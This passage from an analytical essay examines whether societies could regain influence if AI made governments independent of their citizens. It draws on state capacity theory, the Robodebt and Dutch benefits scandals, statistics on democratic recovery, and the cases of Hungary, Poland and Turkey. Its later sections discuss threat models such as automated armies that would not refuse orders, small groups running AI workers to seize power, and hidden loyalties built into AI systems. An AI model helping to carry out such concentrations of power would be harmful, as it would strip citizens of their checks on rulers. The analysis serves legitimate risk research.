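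In all of these cases, the state that lost capacity became weaker. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to make the state stronger. They describe a state with less crime, less petty corruption, more tax revenue and more efficient services, but where citizens find it increasingly hard to influence or even understand what the government does. AI officials would not take bribes or build their own power bases, which makes them attractive to both honest reformers and dictators. The decay of weak states is therefore poor evidence about this danger, and strong states that faced weak societies are a better comparison.

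Acemoglu and Robinson, whose theory of the franchise rests on the fear of revolt, argue in *The Narrow Corridor* (2019) that liberty survives only where state and society are about equally strong. Acemoglu told MIT News that the conflict between them "creates a narrow corridor in which liberty flourishes". People dominate one another if the state is too weak, but the state dominates everyone if society is too weak to check it.

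In *Weak, Despotic, or Inclusive?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2022) turn this into a model. Elites build up the state's capacity, and citizens build up their own capacity to act together through unions, clubs, parties and protests. The two sides then compete for control, and luck partly decides who wins. Both sides work hardest when the contest is close, because a little more strength is then most likely to decide it.

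Suppose luck can add or take away up to 20 points of the citizens' strength, with every value equally likely. If the state is 5 points ahead, citizens win 37.5 per cent of the time, and building 4 more points of strength raises this to 47.5 per cent. If the state is 30 points ahead, citizens never win, even with 4 more points, so they have little reason to keep organising. Their capacity then shrinks and the gap grows.

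Now suppose AI adds 25 points to the state and nothing to society. A state that was 5 points ahead would be 30 ahead, and its citizens would give up. But a state that was 30 points behind, perhaps because clans or warlords ran most of the country, would be only 5 behind. Competing would now be worthwhile, and state and society might both grow stronger. The same technology could therefore help a very weak state such as Somalia and endanger a democracy. If AI added 25 points to both sides, the balance wouldn't change.

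This model leaves more room for permanent loss than Besley and Persson's. Two countries with identical conditions can reach different outcomes because one started slightly further from the middle, and a temporary push can have lasting effects (hysteresis). Acemoglu and Robinson also conclude that the longer a country has been despotic, the harder it is to leave that path. The recovery rate would then fall over time, as it does under lock-in.

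Their main evidence is a historical comparison of three countries. Prussia and Switzerland both belonged to the Holy Roman Empire in 1600 and shared many of its institutions, but Prussia became despotic while the Swiss state stayed accountable. Montenegro was mountainous and had strong clans, as parts of Switzerland once did, but it had hardly any state until the twentieth century. These cases were chosen to illustrate the theory, so they can't test it. Some autocracies with capable states have also become democratic. South Korea had a strong state under military-backed rule from 1961, and mass protests forced free elections in 1987. Kulveit and colleagues attribute such transitions partly to these governments' need to educate their people in order to develop the economy.

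The model's most reassuring result is that despotic states end up with less capacity than inclusive ones, because rulers who already dominate society put less effort into building it. Mann similarly observed that Britain mobilised its society more fully in the Second World War than Nazi Germany or the Soviet Union did. AI could weaken this pattern. Rulers who compete with other countries have a reason to keep building capacity even when nobody at home threatens them, and machines could replace some of the willing cooperation that despots have found hard to get.

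### Robodebt and the Dutch benefits scandal

Governments have already tried replacing officials' judgement with automatic decisions. From 2016 Australia's welfare agency used a system known as Robodebt to find people it had overpaid. The system took a person's yearly income from tax records and assumed it was earned evenly over the year. If someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for six months, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other six, the system would assume an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight and demand some of the benefits back. People then had to prove that they didn't owe the money, sometimes with payslips from years before. The new system increased the number of cases the agency queried from about 20,000 a year to up to 20,000 a week.

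The Dutch tax authority treated thousands of parents who claimed childcare benefits as fraudsters. Parents could have to repay a whole year's benefits, often tens of thousands of euros, because of a missing signature or a small unpaid fee. Officials and a harsh law caused most of the harm, but from 2013 a self-learning program helped select which parents to investigate, and it counted lack of Dutch nationality as a risk factor.

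| | Australia | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|
| People affected | About 443,000 | Over 40,000 parents recognised as victims |
| System in use from | 2016 | 2013 (harsh rules since the mid-2000s) |
| Turning point | November 2019 | October 2019 |
| Who forced the change | Legal aid lawyers and a federal court | A parents' lawyer, the ombudsman, journalists and two members of parliament |
| Political result | Public inquiry after a change of government in 2022 | The government resigned in January 2021 |

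Both governments had early warnings. In March 2017, a member of an Australian tribunal ruled that the method was unlawful. The government didn't appeal, which kept the question away from the higher courts, and it kept using the method for more than two years. Also in 2017, a lawyer at the Dutch tax authority wrote a memo saying that the authority had treated parents unlawfully and should compensate them, but her superiors ignored it. Independent courts were not enough by themselves, since the highest Dutch administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing repayments until 2019.

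Compensation took even longer. Australia began refunding the debts in 2020 and in 2025 agreed to pay a further A$475 million. The Dutch government offered each victim at least €30,000 but was still working through claims in 2025. Some losses were beyond repair, as Dutch authorities had taken more than 2,000 children of affected families into care.

Still, the victims won, which counts against the idea that people have influence only when the state needs them. Most had low incomes, and neither government depended much on their work or taxes. They relied on courts, newspapers and opposition politicians. But both states still needed most of their people, so these cases can't show whether those institutions would survive in a state that didn't. The electoral penalty was also mild in the Netherlands, where Prime Minister Mark Rutte won the election two months after resigning and stayed in office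 until 2024.

Robodebt's results, like England's exam grades in 2020, were easy to check. Anyone with a payslip and a calculator could find Robodebt's mistake. The Dutch risk program was harder to challenge because parents didn't know it existed.

### AI agents in government

Since 2025, governments have begun to use AI agents, which can carry out multi-step tasks instead of just answering questions. In September 2025, Ukraine launched an assistant that issues official income certificates in a chat. In January 2026, the British government announced it would work with Anthropic on an agent to guide job-seekers through public services. The United Arab Emirates has set up an office that uses AI to help draft laws, and Abu Dhabi, one of its emirates, wants to automate all its government processes by 2027.

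Automating administration does not necessarily make a government less dependent on its people. Ukraine has automated more than most countries, but it needs soldiers and taxpayers more than ever. The United Arab Emirates already depends little on its citizens' taxes and has no elected parliament with real power, so automating its administration would remove one of the few remaining reasons to involve citizens.

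In January 2026 the US government began a trial in six states in which private companies use AI to screen requests for certain treatments under Medicare, the public health insurance for older people. A human clinician must confirm each refusal, but the companies earn a share of the savings, which gives them a reason to refuse too often. Robodebt had a similar flaw, because the government had already included the expected savings in its budget.

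AI agents could also make it harder to reverse a loss of staff. In late 2025, after losing a quarter of its employees, the IRS began introducing agents from the software company Salesforce in several offices, including the one that handles taxpayers' appeals. Staff were still supposed to make the final decisions. If the agents work well, the IRS will have less reason to hire and train new staff, and after ten years few people there may know how to judge an appeal without the agents. The IRS might then depend on a supplier that voters can't remove, even if it collects more tax than ever and scores well on every measure of state capacity.

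## How often has democratic backsliding been reversed?

Democratic backsliding resembles gradual disempowerment more closely than falling turnout or declining state capacity do. An elected government weakens courts, media, elections or rights in small steps, none of which amounts to a seizure of power. Researchers' estimates of how often countries recover range from one country in 25 to more than two thirds of cases, mainly because they count different things.

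### One legal step at a time

*On Democratic Backsliding* (Bermeo, 2016) shows that coups against democracies and blatant election-day fraud have become much rarer since the 1960s. *Executive aggrandizement*, in which elected leaders weaken the checks on their power one by one, has spread instead. These leaders act legally, through referendums, new laws or courts they already control, so they can say that the people voted for the changes. Many also tilt elections long before polling day, for example by keeping opponents off television or changing the electoral rules.

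In Turkey, democracy eroded as legal changes accumulated. Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's party won the 2002 election, and in 2004 a new penal code let prosecutors charge journalists for discussing subjects the authorities considered controversial. In 2010 voters approved about two dozen constitutional changes in one referendum. Most were harmless or popular, but one let the president name 14 of the 17 judges on the Constitutional Court. In 2014 the justice minister gained control over the body that disciplines judges, and within six months more than 3,000 judges had lost their posts.

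Few people protest over the rules for appointing an electoral commission. Bermeo adds that leaders can portray judges and journalists who object as defenders of a discredited elite, and that this kind of backsliding tends to happen where the opposition is already weak. In their study of sixteen cases, *The Anatomy of Democratic Backsliding*, Haggard and Kaufman (2021) likewise found that small abuses divide and disorient a government's opponents.

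Opponents often can't agree on whether democracy is in danger. *Alarm or Caution?* (Somer and McCoy, 2026) reports that many Turkish democrats supported the 2010 package of constitutional amendments under the slogan "Insufficient but Yes", because they judged each amendment separately and liked most of them. Sounding the alarm too early can also hurt the opposition. The Venezuelan opposition boycotted the 2005 legislative election, which gave Hugo Chávez's party complete control of the legislature and a path to controlling the Supreme Court.

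### What counts as a recovery?

Most of the statistics come from V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a research institute at the University of Gothenburg. V-Dem asks experts about each country and combines their answers into an index of electoral democracy from 0 to 1. A decline counts as backsliding if it begins with a drop of at least 0.01 in a year and reaches a total of 0.10. A country that lost 0.02 a year would meet this definition only in the fifth year. The statistics therefore leave out declines that are gradual enough. A country that lost 0.009 a year would never meet the definition, although it would lose 0.18 in twenty years.

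*How democracies prevail* (Boese, Edgell and colleagues, 2021) applied these rules to democracies between 1900 and 2019 and found 96 slides, of which 84 had ended. Only 19 of the 84 ended without the country becoming an autocracy. This is the source of the common claim that four in five democracies break down once they start to slide. The figure includes coups, which usually end a democracy quickly, so gradual backsliding alone may lead to autocracy less often. But the countries that stayed democratic in the other 19 cases didn't necessarily regain what they had lost, because a slide also ends if the score stops falling for five years without rising.

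Many democracies that broke down later recovered. *When Autocratization is Reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2024) defines a "turnaround" as a decline of at least 0.10 in a country's democracy score, followed within five years of its end by the start of a rise of at least 0.10. It counts 98 turnarounds between 1900 and 2022, or 48 per cent of all declines that had ended. Since the mid-1990s the share has been 70 per cent. The published version (2025) puts the two figures at 52 and 73 per cent.

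These figures are less encouraging than they look. The 70 per cent is the share of finished episodes of backsliding that turned around (32 of 46), but another 40 episodes were still under way in 2022. If none of those ever turned around, the share would fall to 37 per cent. Quick reversals are also overrepresented among finished episodes, because long declines are more likely to be still under way. More than half of the 98 turnarounds began in countries that were already autocracies. Some of the others were in democracies under German occupation in the Second World War, such as Denmark, which recovered when the Allied armies arrived.

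Nord and colleagues also found that 93 per cent of turnarounds restored or improved a country's original level of democracy. Turnarounds by definition include only countries that had already regained a good deal, so this figure overstates the chance of recovery. Of all 204 finished slides, 45 per cent saw the country return to its old level or better.

V-Dem's *U-turns* (2025), a policy brief, covers only countries that were democracies when backsliding began. Since 1994, democracy broke down in 41 of the 49 episodes with a known outcome, and it returned soon afterwards in 54 per cent of those breakdowns.

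Few recent recoveries have lasted. In *The Myth of Democratic Resilience*, Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr (2025) examined how many of the 21 recoveries since 1994 that ended in democracy kept their new level of democracy for five years. Five were too recent to judge. Of the other 16, only those in Malawi and Mali lasted that long, and both countries had stopped being democracies by the sixth year. Before 1994, about 82 per cent of such recoveries lasted.

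Somer and McCoy use an even stricter standard, which requires a country to return to its original quality of democracy. Of 25 countries that have backslid since 1990, they count only four that met it (Czechia, Guatemala, Poland and Sri Lanka), and only Sri Lanka had continued to meet it for more than five years. Nine were still declining, six had begun to recover and then declined again, and six had started to recover only recently.

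| What counts as a recovery | Cases | Share that recovered |
|---|---|---|
| A sliding democracy never becomes an autocracy | 84 slides, 1900–2019 | 23% |
| Any country regains at least 0.10 soon after a slide | 204 slides, 1900–2022 | 48% |
| The same, since the mid-1990s | 46 slides | 70% |
| A fallen democracy soon becomes one again | 41 breakdowns, 1994–2023 | 54% |
| A restored democracy keeps its level for five years | 16 recoveries since 1994 | 12.5% |
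| A backsliding country regains its original level | 25 countries since 1990 | 16% |
| The same, and keeps it for over five years | 25 countries since 1990 | 4% |

A single hypothetical country could produce most of these results. Suppose its score falls from 0.70 to 0.45, it holds an unfair election, and after a change of government the score climbs to 0.68 and then slips to 0.62. Boese and colleagues would say this democracy broke down, while Nord and colleagues would call it a successful turnaround. Bianchi and colleagues would say the recovery failed, because they allow a fall of no more than 0.05 in five years. Yet V-Dem would not count a fall of 0.06 as a new slide, and the country is still a democracy. The finding that recoveries seldom last depends a good deal on this low threshold. It also depends on the data ending in 2022, because a recovery completed in 2019 or 2020 could already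 have failed the five-year test by then but could not yet have passed it.

The researchers also sometimes disagree about the same country. Somer and McCoy count Sri Lanka as the only lasting recovery, while Bianchi and colleagues use it as an example of how recoveries go wrong. Sri Lankan voters removed President Mahinda Rajapaksa in 2015, but his successor tried to make him prime minister in 2018, and Rajapaksa's brother won the presidency in 2019.

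### Rough yearly rates

Some of these counts can be converted to yearly probabilities, like *p* and *r* in the two-state model. Boese and colleagues report 4,374 years in which a democracy was at risk of starting to slide, and 451 in which one was sliding. For the last two rows of the table, the calculation spreads a five-year result evenly over the five years.

| Event | Evidence | Chance per year |
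|---|---|---|
| A stable democracy starts to slide | 96 times in 4,374 years | 2.2% |
| A sliding democracy breaks down | 65 times in 451 years | 14% |
| A sliding democracy stops in time | 19 times in 451 years | 4% |
| A fallen democracy starts to recover, in the first five years | About half do | 13% |
| A restored democracy slips by more than 0.05, since 1994 | 14 of 16 within five years | 34% |

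The 13 per cent is the closest thing here to a recovery rate. It is many times higher than the one or two per cent a year for dictatorships in general, many of which had never been democracies. Countries seem to have become more likely to regain democracy, but the more recent recoveries look far more fragile. The yearly risk in the last row compares with about 4 per cent before 1994, a large difference even allowing for the small numbers and the low threshold.

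Recovery also seems to get harder the longer backsliding lasts. According to V-Dem, no democracy had fully recovered from a decline that lasted more than a decade, with the possible exception of Bolivia, and successful recoveries took hold within about one electoral cycle. V-Dem concludes that after ten years a reversal is "close to impossible", which would amount to lock-in.

The definitions partly explain this pattern. A turnaround counts only if it begins within five years of the end of the decline, which excludes most long dictatorships. Argentina's return to democracy in 1983 doesn't count because the recovery began six years after the decline ended. Chile's return in 1990, after almost seventeen years of military rule, doesn't count either. So the figures are of little use for estimating how often democracy returns after a long absence, though Argentina and Chile show that it can.

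The falling recovery rate may also come from differences between countries. Suppose that half of all fallen democracies have a constant 25 per cent chance of recovering each year and the other half have a constant 1 per cent chance. In the first year the average rate is 13 per cent. After ten years nearly all of the first group have recovered, so the average among the remaining countries is only 2.4 per cent. The average falls as it would under lock-in, even though no country's chances have got worse. The distinction matters for AI because acting early improves a country's chances only if the lock-in is real.

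### Is democracy declining at all?

All these rates rely on experts' judgement, and some political scientists doubt that the experts are consistent. Little and Meng argued in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024) that the experts may have become gloomier even if democracy has not got worse. The paper looked at facts that take little judgement to establish, such as how often ruling parties lose elections and whether leaders evade term limits, and found little sign of a global decline over the previous decade.

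V-Dem's researchers replied that they had tested for growing pessimism among their experts and found little. They also argued that data like Little and Meng's miss the subtle methods modern leaders use. This second argument is strong, because a prime minister who controls most of the news and wins an honest count looks much like any other winner in those data. But Little and Meng's best indicator, whether governments still lose elections, is also the one that matters most for recovery.

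For reversals, the bias could push scores up or down. Experts who are relieved to see an authoritarian leader go may raise a country's score too much, then lower it again when the new government disappoints them. That would exaggerate both the number of recoveries and the number that fail, though nobody seems to have tested this.

In *The Resilience of Democracy's Third Wave*, Levitsky and Way criticize scholars for swinging from extreme optimism in the 1990s to extreme pessimism today. Cleary and Öztürk (2022), in *When Does Backsliding Lead to Breakdown?*, attribute some of the pessimism to researchers' attention to Turkey and Venezuela, where leaders succeeded in undermining democracy.

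The size of the decline also depends on whether one averages across countries or people. *Democracy Report 2026*, V-Dem's latest annual report, by Nord, Altman and colleagues, puts the level of democracy in the average country back where it was in 1995, 10 per cent below its 2012 peak. For the average person, it is back to its 1978 level, 30 per cent below its 2003 peak, because populous countries such as India have become less democratic. The report lists 44 countries that are becoming less democratic and 18 that are becoming more so, ten of which are recovering from an earlier decline. It also finds that the United States is no longer a liberal democracy, for the first time in over fifty years, though American elections had not deteriorated by the end of 2025.

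International IDEA's 2025 report found that 94 countries, 54 per cent of those it covers, had declined in at least one aspect of democracy over five years, while 55 had improved in at least one. A country can appear in both groups. Both International IDEA and V-Dem find more decline than progress, but International IDEA also counts smaller declines, such as a small loss of press freedom, that would not put a country on V-Dem's list.

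### Hungary after sixteen years

On 12 April 2026, Hungarians voted out Viktor Orbán, who had governed for sixteen years. Four days earlier, Somer and McCoy had named Hungary among the countries where democracy was still eroding.

Orbán's party, Fidesz, won 53 per cent of the vote in 2010 and two thirds of the seats, enough to change Hungary's constitution without other parties' votes. Within a year it had written a new one. It enlarged the Constitutional Court from 11 judges to 15 and filled the new places itself. It also lowered the retirement age for judges from 70 to 62, which pushed out more than 200 of them. By the time the European Union's highest court ruled against this, most of their posts had gone to others. In 2018, businessmen friendly to the government donated nearly 500 newspapers, websites and broadcasters to a single pro-government foundation. V-Dem has classed Hungary as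 an electoral autocracy since 2018.

A new electoral law favoured the largest party. More than half of the seats went to the winners of single-member districts, and the winners' surplus votes counted again towards their party's national list. In 2014 Fidesz won 45 per cent of the vote and two thirds of the seats.

The challenger, Péter Magyar, came from the Fidesz elite and had been married to Orbán's justice minister. He broke with the party in February 2024, after Hungary's president had pardoned a man who helped cover up sexual abuse at a children's home. Four months later his new party, Tisza, won about 30 per cent of Hungary's vote in the European election. It campaigned on corruption, hospitals and the cost of living, after inflation had passed 25 per cent in early 2023. Opposition voters left the older parties and united behind Tisza.

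In Hungary's April 2026 election, 79 per cent of registered voters turned out. Tisza won 55.3 per cent of the vote and 141 of the 199 seats (71 per cent), eight more than it needed to change the constitution. The electoral rules, which Orbán had designed to magnify a Fidesz victory, magnified Tisza's. Orbán accepted the result.

Tisza therefore has the legal power to undo nearly everything Fidesz enacted. It campaigned on promises to join the European Public Prosecutor's Office, which investigates the misuse of EU money, to limit prime ministers to two terms and to make public broadcasting impartial. But Fidesz left its own people in posts with long terms, including constitutional judges appointed for twelve years and a chief prosecutor appointed for nine. A two-thirds majority can change the rules for these posts, but removing the holders early would repeat what Fidesz did to the judges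 in 2012. Changes in the ownership of private media, and the fortunes that Orbán's allies made from public contracts, are harder to reverse by law.

It is too early to count Hungary as a recovery. The election was less than eight months ago, and in an average turnaround the rise in democracy alone takes 3.7 years. V-Dem's first post-election scores are due in 2027, and by Somer and McCoy's standard the recovery could not count as sustained before 2031. Bianchi and colleagues warn that new governments often keep the excessive powers they inherit, and Tisza now faces as few formal checks as Fidesz did in 2010.

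Still, the election has refuted one version of the claim that long backsliding is irreversible. Hungary's government lost and left office after sixteen years in power, even though it had most of the media and all the main institutions on its side. If Hungary's score returns to its old level, the country will be the clearest exception so far to V-Dem's ten-year rule.

### Poland and Turkey

Poland's backsliding lasted half as long as Hungary's, but its new government has had less power to reverse it. The Law and Justice party took control of public broadcasting and the Constitutional Tribunal soon after winning the 2015 election. It lost its majority in October 2023, when three opposition alliances won 248 of 460 seats and then made Donald Tusk prime minister. President Andrzej Duda, an ally of Law and Justice, could still veto legislation, and overriding a veto takes three fifths of the votes,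 or 276 if everyone is present.

Tusk's government passed two bills to reform the Tribunal, and Duda tried to stop them with his veto power and the Tribunal itself. The government had more success when it went around the law. In December 2023 it replaced the heads of public television and radio without the president's consent and then put the companies into liquidation, which even some critics of the old government thought was legally doubtful. Governments trying to restore democracy face a dilemma, because the old regime's appointees can block reform for years if the government follows the rules, but breaking them gives the next authoritarian government an excuse to do the same.

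In June 2025, Poles narrowly elected Karol Nawrocki, another president backed by Law and Justice, so the deadlock continued. Somer and McCoy still count Poland as having returned to its original quality of democracy, but too recently for them to call the recovery sustained. Bianchi and colleagues think the country may only be alternating between two camps. Either way, the comparison with Hungary suggests that the size of the opposition's victory can matter more than how long the backsliding lasted.

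In Turkey, Erdoğan has been in power for longer than Orbán was. After a failed coup in 2016, his government dismissed more than 100,000 public employees, and a year later voters narrowly approved a constitution that gave the president most of the power. The opposition kept competing and sometimes won. After the authorities annulled its narrow victory in Istanbul's 2019 mayoral election, its candidate, Ekrem İmamoğlu, won the rerun by about 800,000 votes. But a united opposition lost the 2023 presidential election by 48 per cent to 52. In March 2025 the police arrested İmamoğlu, days before his party chose him as its presidential candidate.

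Magyar, by contrast, stayed free and on the ballot. Hungary's EU membership probably helped, but Turkey's government also had loyal voters, an army and police it had thoroughly purged, and a real coup attempt to justify its emergency powers. There are too few cases to tell which difference was decisive. Venezuela shows that winning an election is not always enough. In January 2016, Bermeo took hope from the opposition's landslide there the month before. Within two years, the government's judges and a new constituent assembly had stripped the elected legislature of its powers.

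### How countries got democracy back

Democratic backsliding most often ends when the government loses an election and accepts the result. V-Dem found that fair elections and independent electoral authorities helped bring about almost half of all turnarounds between 2000 and 2023. But the political scientist Javier Corrales argues in an ECPS interview, *Prof. Corrales*, that even heavily manipulated elections can remove leaders who are eroding democracy. Usually the opposition has to unite first, as it did in Poland and Hungary.

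Courts can stop a leader between elections. Boese and colleagues found that eroding democracies were clearly more likely to survive if they had independent courts, but that strong legislatures made no measurable difference. Malawi's judges annulled a flawed presidential election in 2020, and the opposition won the repeat. South Korea needed both its parliament and its courts. When President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in December 2024, parliament voted it down within hours, and the Constitutional Court removed him from office four months later.

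Protest often makes judges and politicians braver. Large demonstrations preceded the Malawian ruling and the removal of an earlier South Korean president in 2017. In North Macedonia, protests over a wiretapping scandal led to an agreement on early elections, after which the government fell. But protest can also give a government a reason to arrest its opponents.

In several countries, the decisive people came from the leader's own side, as Magyar did. In Ecuador, Rafael Correa's former vice-president, Lenín Moreno, succeeded him in 2017, then turned against him and held a referendum that restored term limits. In Brazil, the commanders of the army and air force refused to join Jair Bolsonaro's plan to stay in power after he lost the 2022 election. Such refusals are possible because leaders have to rule through other people, and AI might change that.

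Foreign governments have helped reverse backsliding with money, pressure and occasionally troops. The EU withheld billions of euros from both Poland and Hungary over the rule of law, and in February 2024 it began releasing up to €137 billion to Poland based on Tusk's plans. When the Gambian president Yahya Jammeh refused to accept defeat, soldiers from neighbouring countries crossed the border in January 2017, and he went into exile. But Bianchi and colleagues note that Western governments have cut their spending on democracy abroad and now hesitate to criticise rigged elections, for fear of driving countries towards China or Russia.

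Democracy Digest's *International support can fuel democratic resurgence* summarises eight recent reversals, including those in Ecuador, North Macedonia and Zambia. They shared mass protest, a united opposition, limits on the leader's power and foreign support. This list can mislead because it includes only successes. Turkey and Venezuela, where backsliding has not been reversed, have also had huge protests and united oppositions.

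*Democracy in Trouble* (Williamson, Akor and Edgell, 2024) pairs democracies that survived with similar ones that didn't. The leaders in both groups attacked the media, civil society and the courts in much the same ways. Where democracy survived, the leader had made serious mistakes, such as a major policy failure or a miscalculated gamble. Yoon's martial law and the Hungarian pardon both fit this pattern. If that is the main difference, the recovery rate depends partly on how often leaders make such mistakes, and a leader with better advice would be harder to remove.

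## Where does the comparison with AI fail?

In nearly every past recovery, people regained influence over a country that still depended on their work. Polish strikers could shut down the shipyards, and if Viktor Orbán had refused to leave office in 2026, he would have needed police officers willing to keep him there. AI could remove this leverage, but some ways of regaining influence never relied on it much.

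### Which means of recovery need human work?

The table shows the probable effect on each means of recovery if machines could do all the work an economy and a government need, including that of the police and the army.

| Means of recovery | What makes it work | Effect of full automation |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | Rulers or employers lose something when people stop working | Removes it |
| Refusal by soldiers and officials | Rulers need people to carry out orders | Removes it, unless the machines can refuse |
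| Elections | The loser leaves office | Weakens it |
| Courts | Officials obey judgments | Weakens it |
| Defection by insiders | Leaders rule through people who could turn against them | Weakens it |
| Outside pressure | Other states are strong and want a change | Leaves it, unless one power dominates |
| Generational change | New voters think differently, and leaders die | Mostly leaves it |

Automation would weaken strikes unevenly. In a mostly automated economy, the few people whose work still mattered, such as technicians in power stations and chip factories, might be able to stop everything, much as Iran's oil workers once did. But they might not want to strike for everyone else's sake. Jedlička expects people whose jobs depend on AI to form a bloc of "AI-loyalists" who defend it. Strikes are more useful before automation. Hollywood's writers stopped work for 148 days in 2023 and won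 limits on how studios could use AI, because the studios couldn't yet replace them.

Courts depend more on people's obedience than on their labour. The victims of Robodebt won even though the Australian government hardly needed their work, but officials still had to stop collecting the debts. If a machine collected them, the result would depend on whether it followed the court or the minister. A country could require its government's AI systems to follow court rulings even when a minister orders otherwise, which would make them more law-abiding than some human officials have been. Elections raise the same problem, because somebody has to transfer control of the machines to the winner.

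Insiders would have less power to bring down a leader who needed fewer of them. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, told Qureshi in a December 2025 interview that anyone who wants to stage a coup, invade a country or run Amazon needs many other people to cooperate, which limits how extreme a plan can be. Hadshar expects AI to remove this limit, because a small group could run as many AI workers as its computers could support.

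Pressure from other countries doesn't depend on the work of the people it helps. Hadshar points out that other countries conquered Nazi Germany, and that the Soviet Union lost a visible competition with states that had different systems. A single world power would face neither threat. Several powers might also divide the world between them and have AI systems enforce the deal forever, if that is technically possible. A foreign government that no longer needed its own citizens might still want to weaken its rivals, but it would have little reason to insist that they hold free elections.

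Many dictatorships have ended because the dictator died. Spain held free elections in June 1977, less than two years after Francisco Franco's death. Franco had chosen King Juan Carlos to preserve the regime, but the king helped to dismantle it. An AI system might carry out a dead ruler's instructions more faithfully than a human successor would.

How far the recovery rate would fall depends on whether these means work independently. Suppose a country has a 2 per cent chance per year of regaining lost influence, half of it through strikes and refusals. If the other means work independently, removing strikes and refusals cuts the rate to 1 per cent, and an average loss lasts 100 years instead of 50. But elections and courts may succeed largely because soldiers and officials would refuse to help a ruler who ignored them. If only a tenth of the recoveries through other means could happen without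 the threat of refusal, the rate would fall to 0.1 per cent and an average loss would last 1,000 years. The second calculation is probably closer to the truth, at least for elections.

### What happens when soldiers refuse?

The best-known data on this come from *Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth, 2008), which covers 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006, most of them attempts to overthrow a regime, end a foreign occupation or break away from a state. A campaign counted as successful if it reached its goal within two years of ending and clearly contributed to the result. By this standard, 53 per cent of mainly nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26 per cent of violent ones.

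Stephan and Chenoweth counted defections only when security forces stopped carrying out orders on a large scale. Where the regime used violence against a campaign, such defections more than quadrupled the campaign's chances of success.

In the kind of statistical model they used, "chances" most naturally means odds. Quadrupling the odds would raise a campaign's probability of success from 20 per cent to 50 per cent. If soldiers defected in a third of campaigns, the average success rate would be 30 per cent, and automating the army would reduce it to 20 per cent. That would be a serious loss, but protest would still sometimes work.

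The true effect could be smaller, because soldiers often change sides once they think a regime is finished. It could also be much larger, because rulers who doubt their troops may give way before testing their loyalty, and a count of large-scale defections can miss such cases. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, East Germany, past thousands of armed police and soldiers. Some members of the factory militias had refused to turn out, and the local leaders let the march go ahead.

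It is unclear whether peaceful protest makes soldiers more likely to defect. Stephan and Chenoweth expected it to but found no significant effect. In *Disaggregating Defection*, Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates (2025) describe the evidence as "limited and mixed". They think this is partly because researchers have lumped different kinds of disloyalty together.

Even the general advantage of nonviolence is now disputed. Chenoweth and Stephan (2011) concluded in *Why Civil Resistance Works*, the book that grew out of the article, that nonviolent campaigns had been more than twice as effective as violent ones. Crabtree and Holbein (2026) found in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?* that the book misreported some results and that others disappeared after reasonable changes to the statistical models. Chenoweth and Stephan published corrected tables in April 2026. Chenoweth's *Data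 Projects* also lists an August working paper with Stephan whose title describes the evidence as "surprisingly strong". The dispute matters less for a country with an automated army, because neither kind of campaign would have soldiers to win over.

A more important limitation, which Stephan and Chenoweth acknowledge, is that their data omit nonviolent campaigns that governments crushed at the beginning, because these leave few records. AI could make such early failures much more common.

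Page writes that towards the end of the East German regime, its secret police, the Stasi, employed around 90,000 people and had roughly 190,000 informants in a country of 16 million, or about one employee or informant for every 57 inhabitants. An AI system could watch every citizen for a fraction of the cost. Page also cites a study which found that local unrest in China led governments to buy more facial recognition technology.

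But the Stasi did not save East Germany, even though it knew a great deal about the opposition in 1989. The government still needed people who were willing to shoot protesters. A government with cheap surveillance and automated forces would be able to monitor the opposition and suppress it without depending on anyone's willingness to shoot.

Machines could also refuse orders if their makers built them to. A company might secretly design its systems to shut down if a government used them to seize power. But Hadshar told Qureshi that auditors looking for secret loyalties, to stop companies from staging coups, would remove this safeguard too. A public rule that military AI must never fire on peaceful protesters would avoid the secrecy, but it would protect people only as long as those who controlled the system's training wanted to keep it.

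### Would people resist in time?

Jedlička argues that these scenarios portray the public as too passive. People act on what they believe is happening, so if voters blame AI for layoffs, it hardly matters politically whether AI caused them. People can even prevent a predicted outcome because the forecast alarmed them. Expectations of advanced AI could also set off an upheaval, which Jedlička calls a "social singularity", possibly long before the technology arrives. Professionals who lose their jobs to AI may also organise better than earlier displaced workers did.

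Countries would also not all follow the same path. Jedlička suggests that Europe's labour protections might soften the shock, while the Chinese Communist Party's strong hold over society and the economy lets it control the development and use of AI more tightly. These differences make it less likely that people everywhere would lose influence at the same time, although a country that holds back may come under pressure from those that don't.

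The historical examples of resistance are less encouraging. Jedlička mentions the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing riots of the early 1830s, in which farm workers destroyed threshing machines. Britain sent about 12,000 troops against the Luddites and made machine-breaking punishable by death. After the Swing riots, courts transported about 500 people to Australia.

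Yet the Swing riots may have had a large political effect. Aidt and Franck linked this violence to the 1831 election, which made the Reform Act of 1832 possible. The rioters could not keep machines off the farms for good, but they may have helped to win the vote for middle-class men, though most farm workers did not get it until 1884.

Jedlička accepts that resistance to AI could fail too, and that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order for decades. Societies have usually escaped technological traps in the past, but this is limited reassurance because only the societies that survived can look back on that record.

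Political leaders did react to AI in autumn 2026. Six American technology companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year, under a voluntary accord with the White House. Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which has no deadlines or common limits on risk. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. The US Treasury secretary said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, but no written statement from their meeting mentions this. At a UN conference in Geneva, governments gave experts two years to draft rules on autonomous weapons but did not decide whether the rules would be binding.

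So people may well notice and object, but none of these measures would stop a government from replacing its soldiers or officials with machines. The Geneva rules could eventually limit the automation of armies if the countries with the most advanced weapons accept them.

Speed may matter more than willingness. Suppose that elections are held every four years, and that AI does 5 per cent of a government's work at the time of one election. If that share doubles every year, AI will do 80 per cent by the next election. Voters would have thought the subject minor at the first election, and most officials would already have gone by the second. If the share doubled every five years instead, the same change would take twenty years, with four elections in between.

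Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, sees the gradual pace as a reason to worry less. People would understand the problem much better once it began, and could use AI to help solve it, whereas a sudden takeover might leave no time to respond. This argument is good if the process takes decades, but weaker if it takes a few years, because institutions designed to work at human speed might not keep up.

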